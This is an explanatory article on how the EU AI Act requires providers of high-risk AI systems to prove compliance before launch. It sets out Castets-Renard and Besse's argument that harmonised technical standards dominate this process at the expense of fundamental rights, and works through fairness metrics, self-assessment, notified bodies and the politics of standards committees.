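# Céline Castets-Renard on certification and technical standards in the EU AI Act

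## How the AI Act makes providers prove compliance in advance, and how Castets-Renard came to study it

Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and the French statistician Philippe Besse studied how the European Union's AI Act makes companies prove that a high-risk AI system complies with the law before they sell it. They conclude that technical standards dominate this proof "au détriment des droits fondamentaux" (to the detriment of fundamental rights). These are the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and access to a court.

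The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Castets-Renard and Besse's argument is about the proposal and predates the final text.

### The lawyer, the statistician and their chapter

Castets-Renard came to AI from internet law, a field in which she published one of the first French books in 2009. According to the profile *Céline Castets-Renard*, last updated in June 2022, she taught private law at Université Toulouse Capitole from 2002, became a professor there in 2012, and moved to the University of Ottawa's Civil Law Section in July 2019. In between, she did research stays at Fordham and Yale. She is now a full professor at Ottawa and holds a Canada Research Chair in international and comparative AI law, at the higher of the programme's two levels,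 according to the university's *Castets Renard, Céline*.

The University of Ottawa's *A new era of AI governance* reports that she was also appointed a vice-chair for the EU's first code of practice on general-purpose AI, in the group dealing with transparency and copyright. The code concerns a different part of the Act from the one she criticises with Besse.

Besse is a professor of statistics in Toulouse, and he and Castets-Renard had written together before. Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018), in *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?*, looked at algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. They noted that neither French law nor the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, mentioned the risk of error in an automated decision. They ended by listing a few possible controls: oversight by institutions, an ethics charter, or an outside audit leading to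 a label. The last is close to certification, and they discussed it more than two years before the Commission's proposal. Besse has also written about European conformity on his own, in a paper on elementary statistical tools in *Statistique et Société*.

Their joint chapter circulated as a working paper in 2022. The French version appeared in early 2023 in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (pp. 599–628), a collection that Castets-Renard edited with the lawyer Jessica Eynard. Castets-Renard and Eynard (2023) also published an English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Law*, in Brussels. The book has some forty authors from seven countries, according to *"Law, accountability and social trust in AI" chair*, a page from ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute where Castets-Renard has held a research chair.

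### What "ex ante accountability" means

Ex ante accountability is the duty to prove that a system meets the rules before anyone sells or uses it. A company has this duty even if its system would never have hurt anybody. Liability, by contrast, applies after someone suffers harm and sues, when a court decides who pays.

The French word *responsabilité* can mean either accountability or liability, so the chapter's French title, *Responsabilité ex ante de l'AI Act*, includes "ex ante" to specify the first. The book's part on *responsabilité* has two divisions. This chapter opens the one on the time before deployment, and the one on the time after includes chapters on civil liability in Quebec and the EU. The English title uses "accountability". Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, cite the pair when they describe the Act as an "ex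 ante accountability framework for AI".

Castets-Renard was writing about accountability before there was an AI Act. In 2019 the EU's main rules on automated decisions were in the GDPR, and Castets-Renard (2019) asked in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond* whether they were strong enough. In that paper, accountability means that the organisation holding the data is responsible for complying with the law's principles and must also have a mechanism to ensure that it complies. Liability is a further possibility when an automated decision causes harm.

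Four of her reasons for not relying on blame after the fact came from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Many people work on one system, so no single person is clearly at fault. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people are tempted to blame the computer, and companies own software without taking on liability for it. In her view, the GDPR did not make up for this. It gives people a right to have a human intervene in some automated decisions, but no right to an explanation of the individual decision, and the human who intervenes may be unable to review what the machine did.

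Accountability in this sense is weaker than what the AI Act later required. Besse and colleagues observed that under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it controls the security of personal data if it is inspected. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must have proof of compliance ready before launch, even if it is never inspected.

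One passage of the 2019 article comes close to a rule of that kind. France's Constitutional Council had decided in 2018 that public authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Drawing on this decision, Castets-Renard suggested that the law might prohibit some kinds of algorithm when nobody can explain the result to the person who asks. She also proposed telling people that a system exists and what it is for, audits by scholars or public regulators, a powerful regulator with real penalties, and a specific law that would apply whether or not a system processes personal data. She thought self-regulation was too weak and wanted clear, binding rules.

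The AI Act is the separate, binding law that Castets-Renard wanted, but it differs from her position on audits. For many high-risk systems, the company that built the system also checks it before launch.

While she and Besse were writing, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) were proposing a stricter rule in *From Transparency to Justification*. They wanted the law to presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer had shown that it was not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate, and suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. The AI Act also places the burden of proof on the developer at first, but it presumes that a developer who follows the right technical standard has complied. Castets-Renard and Besse devote the last section of their chapter to that presumption.

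### Four levels of risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gornet and Maxwell describe four levels of risk. Unacceptable practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet set requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face no new obligations.

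Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and subjects to an outside check, as with some medical devices. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The Commission can add to the list. Castets-Renard has written separately about this classification in *The EU AI Act risk classification of AI systems* (2023), where she asks whether it suits consumer protection.

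Suppose a company makes a program that ranks several hundred applications for a job and passes the top twenty to a recruiter. Annex III covers software that analyses and filters job applications. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people, and ranking candidates by their likely performance is profiling. The program is therefore a high-risk system, and the company is its provider. The employer who buys the program has much lighter duties.

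### From essential requirements to the CE mark

The provider's next obligations come from EU product-safety law, whose current form, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. The legislator sets *essential requirements*, which are general legal requirements that a product must meet, and leaves the technical detail to standards. For example, EU law requires the parts of a toy for children under three to be too large to swallow or inhale. A European standard tests this with a small cylinder, and any part that fits inside is too small.

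For the CV-sorting program, the essential requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are broad. For instance, the provider has to examine its training data for bias, but the Act sets no numerical limit on that bias.

*Harmonised standards* should supply that detail. The Commission asks a European standards body to write them. For the AI Act, it asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 to write standards on ten subjects. Committees of experts draft them. When the Commission accepts a finished standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard a legal effect.

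If the CV program follows the standard, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but no others. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. The provider may ignore the standard, but it must then show how its own methods satisfy the law. Gornet and Maxwell consider this so much harder that standards are voluntary in theory but nearly obligatory in practice. The presumption applies only to the Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law.

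The next step is the *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the program meets the requirements. For some systems, a notified body carries it out, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated. For recruitment software, the provider does it alone, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the essential requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.

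If the program meets the requirements, the company signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, taking responsibility for the program's compliance, and keeps the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. It registers the program in an EU database and affixes the *CE mark*, which can be digital for software. It may then sell the program in every member state, even if no outsider has examined it. Public authorities can still investigate the program once it is on sale, and a substantial change to it requires a new assessment.

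No provider has to do all this yet. The European Union (2026) has amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

### From product safety to fundamental rights

Manufacturers of toys and machinery would be familiar with most of these steps. But according to Gornet and Maxwell, nobody had used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. The 2012 regulation that gives harmonised standards their legal basis mentions health, safety and the environment, but neither ethics nor fundamental rights. The scope of product law had already been widening, however. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets authorities stop a product that seriously threatens health, safety, the environment "or any other public interest". That last phrase could cover fundamental rights, although the regulation does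 not mention them there.

In the first recital of the AI Act, the European Union aims to improve the internal market and promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Yet the Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC did not expressly ask for a standard on fundamental rights. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the Commission expected all the standards to address trustworthiness, a broader notion that includes ethical values and legal norms.

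Comparing the CV program with the toy shows why this might go wrong. The cylinder gives the same result in Lisbon and in Helsinki, and the toymaker's reasons don't affect it. Suppose the program ranks women below men on average because it gives weight to experience of heavy lifting. A statistician can measure the gap. But under the French law of 2008 that Besse and colleagues discuss, a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. A warehouse might be able to justify the criterion, but an insurance office almost certainly could not. The same program, with the same measured gap, could therefore be lawful for one employer and unlawful for the other, and the provider has to affix the CE mark before it knows who its customers will be.

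## Technical requirements as a means of protecting fundamental rights

The first half of Castets-Renard and Besse's chapter covers what the provider of an AI system must do before launch. Its thesis, given in the heading, is that rules tied to the technical nature of AI are the predominant means of protecting fundamental rights. Its four parts discuss data and confidentiality, error and accuracy, opacity and explanation, and bias and discrimination. Bias takes up about six of the thirteen pages, and opacity little more than one.

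Besse's *European Compliance of AI Systems* (2022), which he wrote alone, covers the same articles and is the source of the statistical detail below. It refers readers to the joint chapter for the legal regime and explains what a statistician would have to do to comply with the Commission's 2021 proposal.

### Three gaps in the law of 2018

The argument predates the proposal. In 2018, Besse and Castets-Renard, with the mathematicians Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes, set confidentiality aside as a well-known problem and examined discrimination, explanation and the quality of decisions. They found little law on any of the three.

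Statisticians had too many definitions of discrimination, and no legal text gave a reason to choose one over another. A French law of June 2018 required public authorities to explain an algorithmic decision in detail to the person concerned, but required much less of private companies. The law did not cover the risk of error, and the four authors wanted a duty to disclose it, like the one for opinion polls.

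The Commission's 2021 proposal had rules on each of these subjects. What remained to criticise was the kind of rule it used.

### Data and confidentiality (Article 10)

Article 10 of the proposal required providers to examine their data before using it to train or test a system. The data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with "appropriate" statistical properties for the people on whom the customer would use the system. Providers also had to look for biases. Besse considers this article fundamental because it puts the slow work of exploring the data back ahead of the automatic work of training.

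Databases that link genes to disease are an example of the problem the article is meant to address. Most of their data come from people of European ancestry, so, as Besse and colleagues pointed out, risk estimates based on them are probably much less accurate for a patient of African or Asian ancestry.

Article 10 protects two rights that can conflict, non-discrimination and privacy. To find out whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group, the provider has to know who belongs to it, but the GDPR restricts the use of that information. Deleting the information makes bias harder to find without removing it, because shopping habits or location data can still reveal a person's origin. Article 10(5) therefore let providers process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as encryption. Besse thinks this avoids "une forme d'hypocrisie"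 (a kind of hypocrisy), since it allows ethnic statistics and so a direct measurement of bias.

The proposal gave no figure for how representative the data must be and no method for weighing the loss of privacy. Besse asks how anyone will compare the risk to people whose sensitive data a company collects with the benefit to them or to the public, and whether the company shouldn't need their explicit consent. These questions remain after the system is deployed, because monitoring its results by group means collecting such data throughout its use.

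### Error, accuracy and robustness (Article 15)

Article 15 required systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and required providers to declare how accurate their systems are. This addressed the 2018 complaint about undisclosed error, and Besse welcomes it as filling an important gap.

Accuracy isn't itself a right in the EU Charter, but it matters to whichever right the decision affects. Besse and colleagues observed that a 30% error rate has different implications when Netflix guesses whether a customer will like a film than when a court estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend and the prisoner's liberty depends on the estimate.

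The proposal set no minimum level of accuracy and no measure of error, and the choice of measure can completely change how well a system appears to perform. If 2% of borrowers default, for example, a program that approves everybody is 98% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the defaulters. Besse lists half a dozen possible measures for yes-or-no predictions and thinks the provider should justify the one it picks.

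The test data matter as much. Academic researchers often test a system on a random part of the data they collected for training, which is cleaner and more uniform than the data the system will process in use. The proposal called for independent test data, but a provider could meet that requirement and still publish a figure that overstates the system's performance, unless the test data have the same defects as real-world data.

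Better testing also won't remove the limits on predicting what one person will do (buy, resign, commit a violent act), because this depends on many factors, some of which nobody can observe. Besse expects such predictions to be worse than those about a controlled industrial process. Many uses in Annex III are predictions about individuals, so the requirement is hardest to meet where rights are most directly at stake.

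### Opacity and explanation (Article 13)

Article 13 required systems to be transparent enough for their "users" to interpret the results and use them properly. These users, called deployers in the adopted Act, are the organisations that run the system, such as an employer. The right at stake is the right to a remedy. Besse (2021), in *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d’IA (AI Act)*, recalls the Commission's argument in its 2020 white paper that opaque algorithms make it hard to detect and prove breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

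But the rejected applicant, who needs the proof, got nothing from Article 13. Besse notes that she would have to rely on the GDPR and the recruiter's professional ethics.

Explanation is also the hardest of the four subjects to measure. Besse thought it far too early to give clear guidance on how to comply, and cited a survey of the field with more than 400 references. The terminology is unsettled too. Besse and colleagues call a decision *interpretable* if one can trace how particular values led to it, and merely *explicable* if one can identify the variables that counted most. The difference matters to the applicant, who may learn that years of experience weighed heavily and still not know whether more experience would have helped her. In a complex model, the same value can raise or lower the result depending on the others.

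Besse and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, raise a further difficulty about timing. Before launch, a provider can explain how its system works in general, but it can explain an individual decision only after the system has made it. A duty to prove compliance in advance therefore cannot provide the explanation that a rejected applicant is most likely to want.

### Bias and discrimination (Articles 10 and 15)

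Besse counted sixteen references to non-discrimination in the white paper. The principle also appears in several recitals of the proposal, but he could not find it stated in the articles. The articles required providers to look for bias in the data, to report performance for the groups concerned, and to deal with feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased results. They did not specify how to measure bias or what to do about it.

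Suppose 300 women and 300 men apply for a job through the CV-sorting program, and we somehow know which of them are suited to it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Suited to the job | 100 | 180 |
| Shortlisted | 90 (30%) | 150 (50%) |
| Suited but rejected | 20 of 100 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Unsuited but shortlisted | 10 of 200 (5%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| All errors | 30 (10%) | 42 (14%) |

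The best-known measure is *disparate impact*, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the protected group divided by the rate in the other group. Perfect equality would be 1. Here it is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8 that American guidelines on hiring have used since 1978, known as the four-fifths rule. An employer below that threshold has to justify its selection on business grounds.

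The program rejects 20% of suited candidates and shortlists 5% of unsuited ones, among both women and men. By this measure, which statisticians call *equalised odds*, it treats the sexes identically. If we count all errors together, it is wrong more often about men.

A better program would not remove the conflict. The share of a group that a program shortlists is *f* + *s*(*t* − *f*), where *s* is the share of the group that is suited, *t* the share of suited people it accepts and *f* the share of unsuited people it accepts. If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men but *s* differs, the shortlisting rates must differ too, unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the program is no better than choosing at random. The provider therefore has to give up either equal shortlisting rates or equal values of *t* and *f*. It should also be suspicious of *s*, since in practice "suited" means whatever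 earlier recruiters or managers recorded.

This conflict has already arisen over COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants and prisoners on their risk of reoffending, which Besse and colleagues used as their main example in 2018. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black people had received a high score much more often than white people. The company that makes COMPAS answered that its error rate was about the same for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that, because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, a score with the kinds of equality the company defended was bound to have unequal rates of false alarms or missed cases. Besse and colleagues thought people should first have asked whether a score that is wrong 30 to 40% of the time is good enough to use at all.

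### A credit score tested several ways

Besse ran a fuller test on 1994 US census data, which researchers often use for this purpose. He took data on 45,000 people and trained several models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Among them, 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men earned that much. He reports a disparate impact, the ratio of these two rates, of 0.38, though the rounded percentages give 0.37.

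Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, widened the gap, with a disparate impact of 0.25 in its predictions. Removing sex from the model raised this only to 0.27, since other variables such as working hours carry much of the same information. The random forest, a more complex method, had a disparate impact of 0.36 and slightly better accuracy (86% against 84%), but it is too opaque for anyone to justify a decision from its parameters.

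French investigators test human recruiters by sending them two applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex. Besse then tried this test on the model, changing only the sex in each file. The ratio was 0.90, well above the American threshold, so a test that works well on people detected no problem in a model whose predictions favoured men four to one.

A simple decision tree was wrong about 17% of the men and 7.9% of the women, but its errors could still favour men. Among people with low incomes, it wrongly gave a favourable prediction to 8.1% of men and only 1.6% of women. A bank using it would therefore take more risks on men.

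To reduce bias, Besse trained a separate model for each sex and lowered the score that women needed, from 0.5 to 0.2 in the case of the tree. This reduced every kind of bias he measured, but it also lowered accuracy and led to more bad loans. He defends it as a degree of positive discrimination, though a court might not agree. In *It's complicated*, a study of how fairness measures relate to EU discrimination law, Meding (2025) explains that direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, and that it requires no intent. A man who is refused a loan with a score of 0.3 has an obvious complaint if a woman with the same score gets one.

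### Who chooses the measure

Neither the 2021 proposal nor the adopted Act names a measure of bias or a threshold, so someone else must choose them. Besse concluded that the proposal left the choice to the system's designer, and thought the authorities were unlikely to make it. A technical standard could, but in his 2021 notes he doubted that this would be easy, because each use in Annex III is so specific. The precedent isn't encouraging either, since Gornet and Maxwell describe a 2021 international standards document on bias that lists all the methods known in the literature.

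A provider that is free to choose its fairness measure can pick the one that suits it, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". In the invented example, the company could truthfully report that its program makes the same mistakes about women and men, and leave out the 0.6.

This seems to me the strongest support for the thesis in the chapter's heading.

Whether a lower shortlisting rate for women is acceptable is a legal and political question, and the answer can differ between a warehouse and an insurance office. Once the question becomes a choice between formulas, an engineer or a committee can answer it without noticing that it is a legal one.

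A good reply, which Besse's own figures support, is that without measurement the right not to suffer discrimination would be almost impossible to enforce against an algorithm. The paired test found no discrimination, and a rejected borrower sees only her own file. Besse concludes that only a rigorous audit of the provider's documentation can give people even minimal protection. Despite his criticisms, he regards the proposal as a notable advance in transparency.

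The reply is convincing about detecting bias, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of measure open. If anything, it supports requiring providers to report several measures side by side. The four-fifths rule also shows that a number need not replace legal judgment. In the United States, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 must explain it, but the ratio does not prove discrimination. The AI Act sets no equivalent threshold for requiring an explanation.

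### How far the adopted text closes the gap

The adopted Act is better on this point than the proposal. Article 10 now mentions discrimination. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Besse had regretted that the proposal lacked this last instruction. Article 9 also requires risk management to cover fundamental rights, a requirement that, as Meding notes, the Council of the EU added in 2022.

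Yet Meding finds that the Act doesn't define bias, and that on a strict reading Article 10 covers only the data that go into a system. Article 15 deals with biased results, but only for systems that keep learning after release. Article 13 probably doesn't require anyone to use a fairness measure.

For Besse's credit score, an examination of the data would reveal the ratio of 0.38 but not its fall to 0.25 under logistic regression, because that happened in the model. The Act requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts, so a conscientious provider would also record the second figure. The provider would still have to decide for itself whether 0.25 was acceptable.

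Article 10 also requires providers to foresee which biases are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Meding considers this very difficult for large models because their individual results are hard to predict. He expects technical standards to supply the missing detail, but warns that they could create a false sense of safety. If the Act requires tests of the data alone, a supporting standard need not require any others.

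If the woman the bank refused sues under ordinary discrimination law, her best evidence will be the 0.25 in the provider's documentation. Besse regarded the question of who besides the bank would be allowed to see it as essential and unresolved.

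## Self-assessment, outside certification and the power of the standards bodies

The second half of Castets-Renard and Besse's chapter is about how to check that a provider has met the requirements. They conclude in its heading that standardisation predominates to the detriment of fundamental rights. They cover the provider's duty to document and log in about two pages, certification by notified bodies in one, and standards with the presumption of conformity in five. They call certification "contrôle externe" (external control) and pair standards with "contrôle interne" (internal control). Although an outside body writes the standards, this pairing follows from how the Act decides who checks what.

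### The file and the logs (Articles 11 and 12)

Every check starts from evidence the provider produced itself. Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. For the CV-sorting program, this documentation describes the program's purpose, design, training data and testing. It also lists the harmonised standards the provider followed, or describes in detail what the provider did instead.

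Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can later trace a risk or a malfunction. The Act lists the minimum contents of these logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For other systems, it leaves the detail to a standard, which has to suit very different systems. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, cite high-frequency trading, where a log may have to capture transactions to the millisecond.

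The amount of detail in a log matters a great deal to a rejected job applicant. The log might record only that the program ranked 400 people on a certain day, or it might also record her score and the version of the program that produced it. Providers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if she hears about the ranking a year later.

### Who checks the system (Article 43)

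The French association Hub France IA (2025) sums up the two routes as self-assessment for some of the uses listed in Annex III and assessment by a notified body for products that EU safety law covers. This is a fair first approximation, but harmonised standards can change which route applies.

| System | Provider follows the harmonised standards in full | Provider does not, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
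| Most uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Internal control | Internal control |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Procedure in the product's own law, which sometimes lets the maker skip the notified body | Procedure in the product's own law, normally with a notified body |

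The company behind the CV program therefore assesses itself even if it ignores the standards.

Whether a biometric system needs an outside check depends on technical standards. A provider must go to a notified body if no relevant standard exists or if it applies only part of one. Once the Commission has cited suitable standards in the Official Journal, a provider that follows them may do without the outside check. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself, can have the same effect. If a system needs an outside check and the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority does the check.

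This rule is the best legal support for Castets-Renard and Besse's heading. Once a standard is finished, certification becomes optional for some of the most intrusive systems in the Act, so certification and standards are not equal safeguards here.

According to the recitals, the Act limits outside assessment of the other systems "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk.

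### What a notified body adds

A body that wants this role applies to an authority in its own country, which notifies the Commission and the other member states. JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act* explains that the body may start work if nobody objects within a set period, which ranges from two weeks to two months depending on the evidence it has submitted.

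A notified body has powers that an applicant or a journalist does not. It reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can refuse the certificate. It can also ask for the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If it still cannot tell whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the model itself.

Outside certification may be a limited safeguard, however. The provider chooses the notified body and pays for its work. When the provider has followed a harmonised standard, the notified body has to take the presumption of conformity into account, so the committee that wrote the standard also influences the outside check. Gornet and Maxwell add that accreditation shows that a body is impartial and technically competent, but not that it has expertise in fundamental rights.

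They also recall that seriously defective breast implants carried the CE mark. A notified body had approved the quality system of the French manufacturer, PIP, but the company filled implants with silicone not authorised for medical use. Outside certification can fail even on a physical question that a laboratory could have settled.

### A trial of self-assessment

There is little direct evidence yet of how well providers will assess themselves. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried self-assessment on RIOT, an art installation that reads a visitor's face through a webcam and changes its film according to the emotion it detects. They rebuilt the installation's emotion recognition model and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works like a long questionnaire. They checked two of its six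 subjects, reliability and fairness, but lacked the time to check others they had rated as equally risky.

The rebuilt original sorted faces into four emotions and was right 54% of the time. The accuracy figure didn't show that the model's average confidence in its answers was about 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. The team discovered this only by testing the model. The training data also had no labels for sex, age or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

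The team added data, labelled the faces by group and trained a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. The results by group were as follows:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 70 or over | 45.6% |

The team concluded that the new model satisfied the catalogue on both subjects. This is good evidence that a structured self-assessment can improve a system, since the team had to find data it lacked to answer the questions about fairness.

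The case is much weaker evidence that a third party could rely on the verdict. Accuracy passed because it exceeded a minimum of 60%, and the gap of almost eight points between racial groups passed because the team considered it acceptable. Neither limit comes from the Act or a harmonised standard. The model was wrong about most people over 70, and the team accepted this because it could not find more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. The team wrote that this problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses, but a company in a hurry might have been less open about it.

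The rise in confidence is also not necessarily an improvement. If 79% is the average over all the model's answers, the model is now overconfident, because only 68% of its answers are correct.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not establish compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and they did not carry out the legal procedure, which also covers the provider's quality management. Article 43 would have required a company selling this system under the high-risk rules to use a notified body, because emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III and there was no harmonised standard to follow.

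### How CEN and CENELEC make a standard

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, whereas an ordinary industrial standard usually begins when enough companies see a use for it. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21. According to Kilian and colleagues, the committee had more than 300 experts from over 20 member states in early 2025 and was working on about 35 documents.

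The experts join through national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany, whose own committees follow the work and send comments. The experts negotiate a draft until they are close to consensus. A public enquiry then lets people outside the standards bodies comment too, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains to its trade union readers. After the committee deals with the comments, the national bodies vote on the text. The Commission then checks the standard against its request, which can take several months, and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

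Many drafts start outside Europe. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the international bodies ISO and IEC to avoid duplicating work, and Gornet and Maxwell report that an existing international standard takes precedence unless it cannot meet the Commission's request. About two thirds of JTC 21's documents build on international ones or are joint projects.

This can work against fundamental rights, but the committee does not accept every international standard. JTC 21 began writing its own standard on AI risk management because the international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, covers risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act covers risks to the people affected.

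### Who takes part and who pays

Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, but an expert's employer usually pays the membership fee, salary and travel, which large companies can easily afford. Kilian and colleagues write that big firms dominate the committees, and that major American technology and consulting companies are often most of the participants. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes civil society as "out-numbered, under-funded".

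The European Commission (2025) replied to the group that organisations with expertise in rights were participating much more than they do for other product laws. It named the consumer body ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, among others. It also said that it was unusually involved in the drafting. The group's account and the Commission's can both be true, since a handful of active groups would be unusually many for product safety but still a small minority in a committee of 300.

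Taking part in standards meetings also doesn't guarantee influence over them. Gornet and Herman (2024) attended JTC 21 meetings, collected data on the participants and interviewed 16 of the experts for *A peek into European standards making for AI*. The interviewees agreed that the process is hard to understand, that too few experts work on AI standards, and that the negotiations are highly diplomatic, with economic and geopolitical interests at stake. Their experience differed with their employer. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis for which Castets-Renard was one of the two reviewers, reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money for the work.

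The two studies show a plausible mechanism for industry influence. A standard takes years of meetings, and an expert who can attend only some of them will miss decisions. But sixteen interviews cannot show how often industry gets the outcome it wants, and neither study traces a particular clause to a particular company.

Companies outside the committees have complaints too. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French company Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, in sectors from healthcare to finance. The researchers report high annual compliance costs, overlapping rules and unequal access to the committees. Companies needed at least twelve months to apply the standards but would have had about six under the timetable at the time. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although it does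 not obviously favour complaints about compliance costs.

Users also pay to read the standards. At the usual price of 100 to 300 euros each, a full set of 35 would cost between 3,500 and 10,500 euros. That sum is trivial for Microsoft but not for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the maker of the CV program had to test.

### Can a standard settle a question about rights?

Unequal participation would matter less if the questions were purely technical. Defenders of the system point out that engineers in industry know how AI systems fail and most legislators don't. A common method also saves each company from inventing its own, which lowers costs and makes products easier to compare.

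Gornet and Maxwell accept much of this, but they object that whether a system violates a right depends on the context and that a judge must decide it. They give the example of facial recognition tests that average the error rates of different groups. A system with error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% in four groups has the same average as one with 3% in each, so the average does not show how poorly the first system works for the fourth group.

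They would therefore let standards define measures, vocabulary and good procedures, but not determine which fairness measure is right for a given use or how much unfairness is acceptable. A standard could require the CV program's maker to report that the program shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men, but a court or regulator would decide whether that is lawful.

Kilian and colleagues want standards to do more. For some requirements, they prefer standards that set a level of performance and let companies decide how to reach it. Companies can plan for a threshold, and software can test some thresholds automatically.

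The presumption of conformity makes it difficult to have both. If the standard sets no acceptable level, the CV program's maker can measure the ratio of 0.6, write it down and be presumed compliant, because it has followed the procedure. If the standard does set a level, a private committee has decided how much inequality the Act tolerates. Gornet and Maxwell recognise that harmonised standards tend to set thresholds because of their legal effect. Their proposal would be easier to apply to ordinary voluntary standards, which carry no presumption of conformity.

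JTC 21 seems to be avoiding thresholds. Gornet finds that the standards bodies are "playing it safe" with general documents, and that the main one, on trustworthiness, may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that also interviewed people involved in the standards, expects neither the Act nor the standards to answer the hard legal and political questions the Act raises.

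If they are right, "the predominance of standardisation" is only half of the problem, because the committee's power would lie mostly in what it leaves unspecified. A vague standard lets the provider decide and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

One could reply that this is a reason to put more about rights into the standards. The risks that the Act regulates include risks to rights, so a standard for reducing them can hardly ignore rights. A committee with enough legal expertise could at least specify whom a provider must consult and which groups it must test. This argument seems right as far as procedure goes. Gornet would go further and write separate standards for particular uses, because a committee that deals only with recruitment can be far more precise than one that must also cover border control and credit.

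### Courts, authorities and independent auditors

Standards remain voluntary, and their defenders point to this when critics call them private legislation. But a provider that departs from a standard has the extra work of proving compliance another way, and Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may also come to distrust that provider, although the Act creates no presumption against it.

The courts have responded by treating harmonised standards more like law. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone that later swelled and damaged a building. The EU's Court of Justice held that it may interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract.

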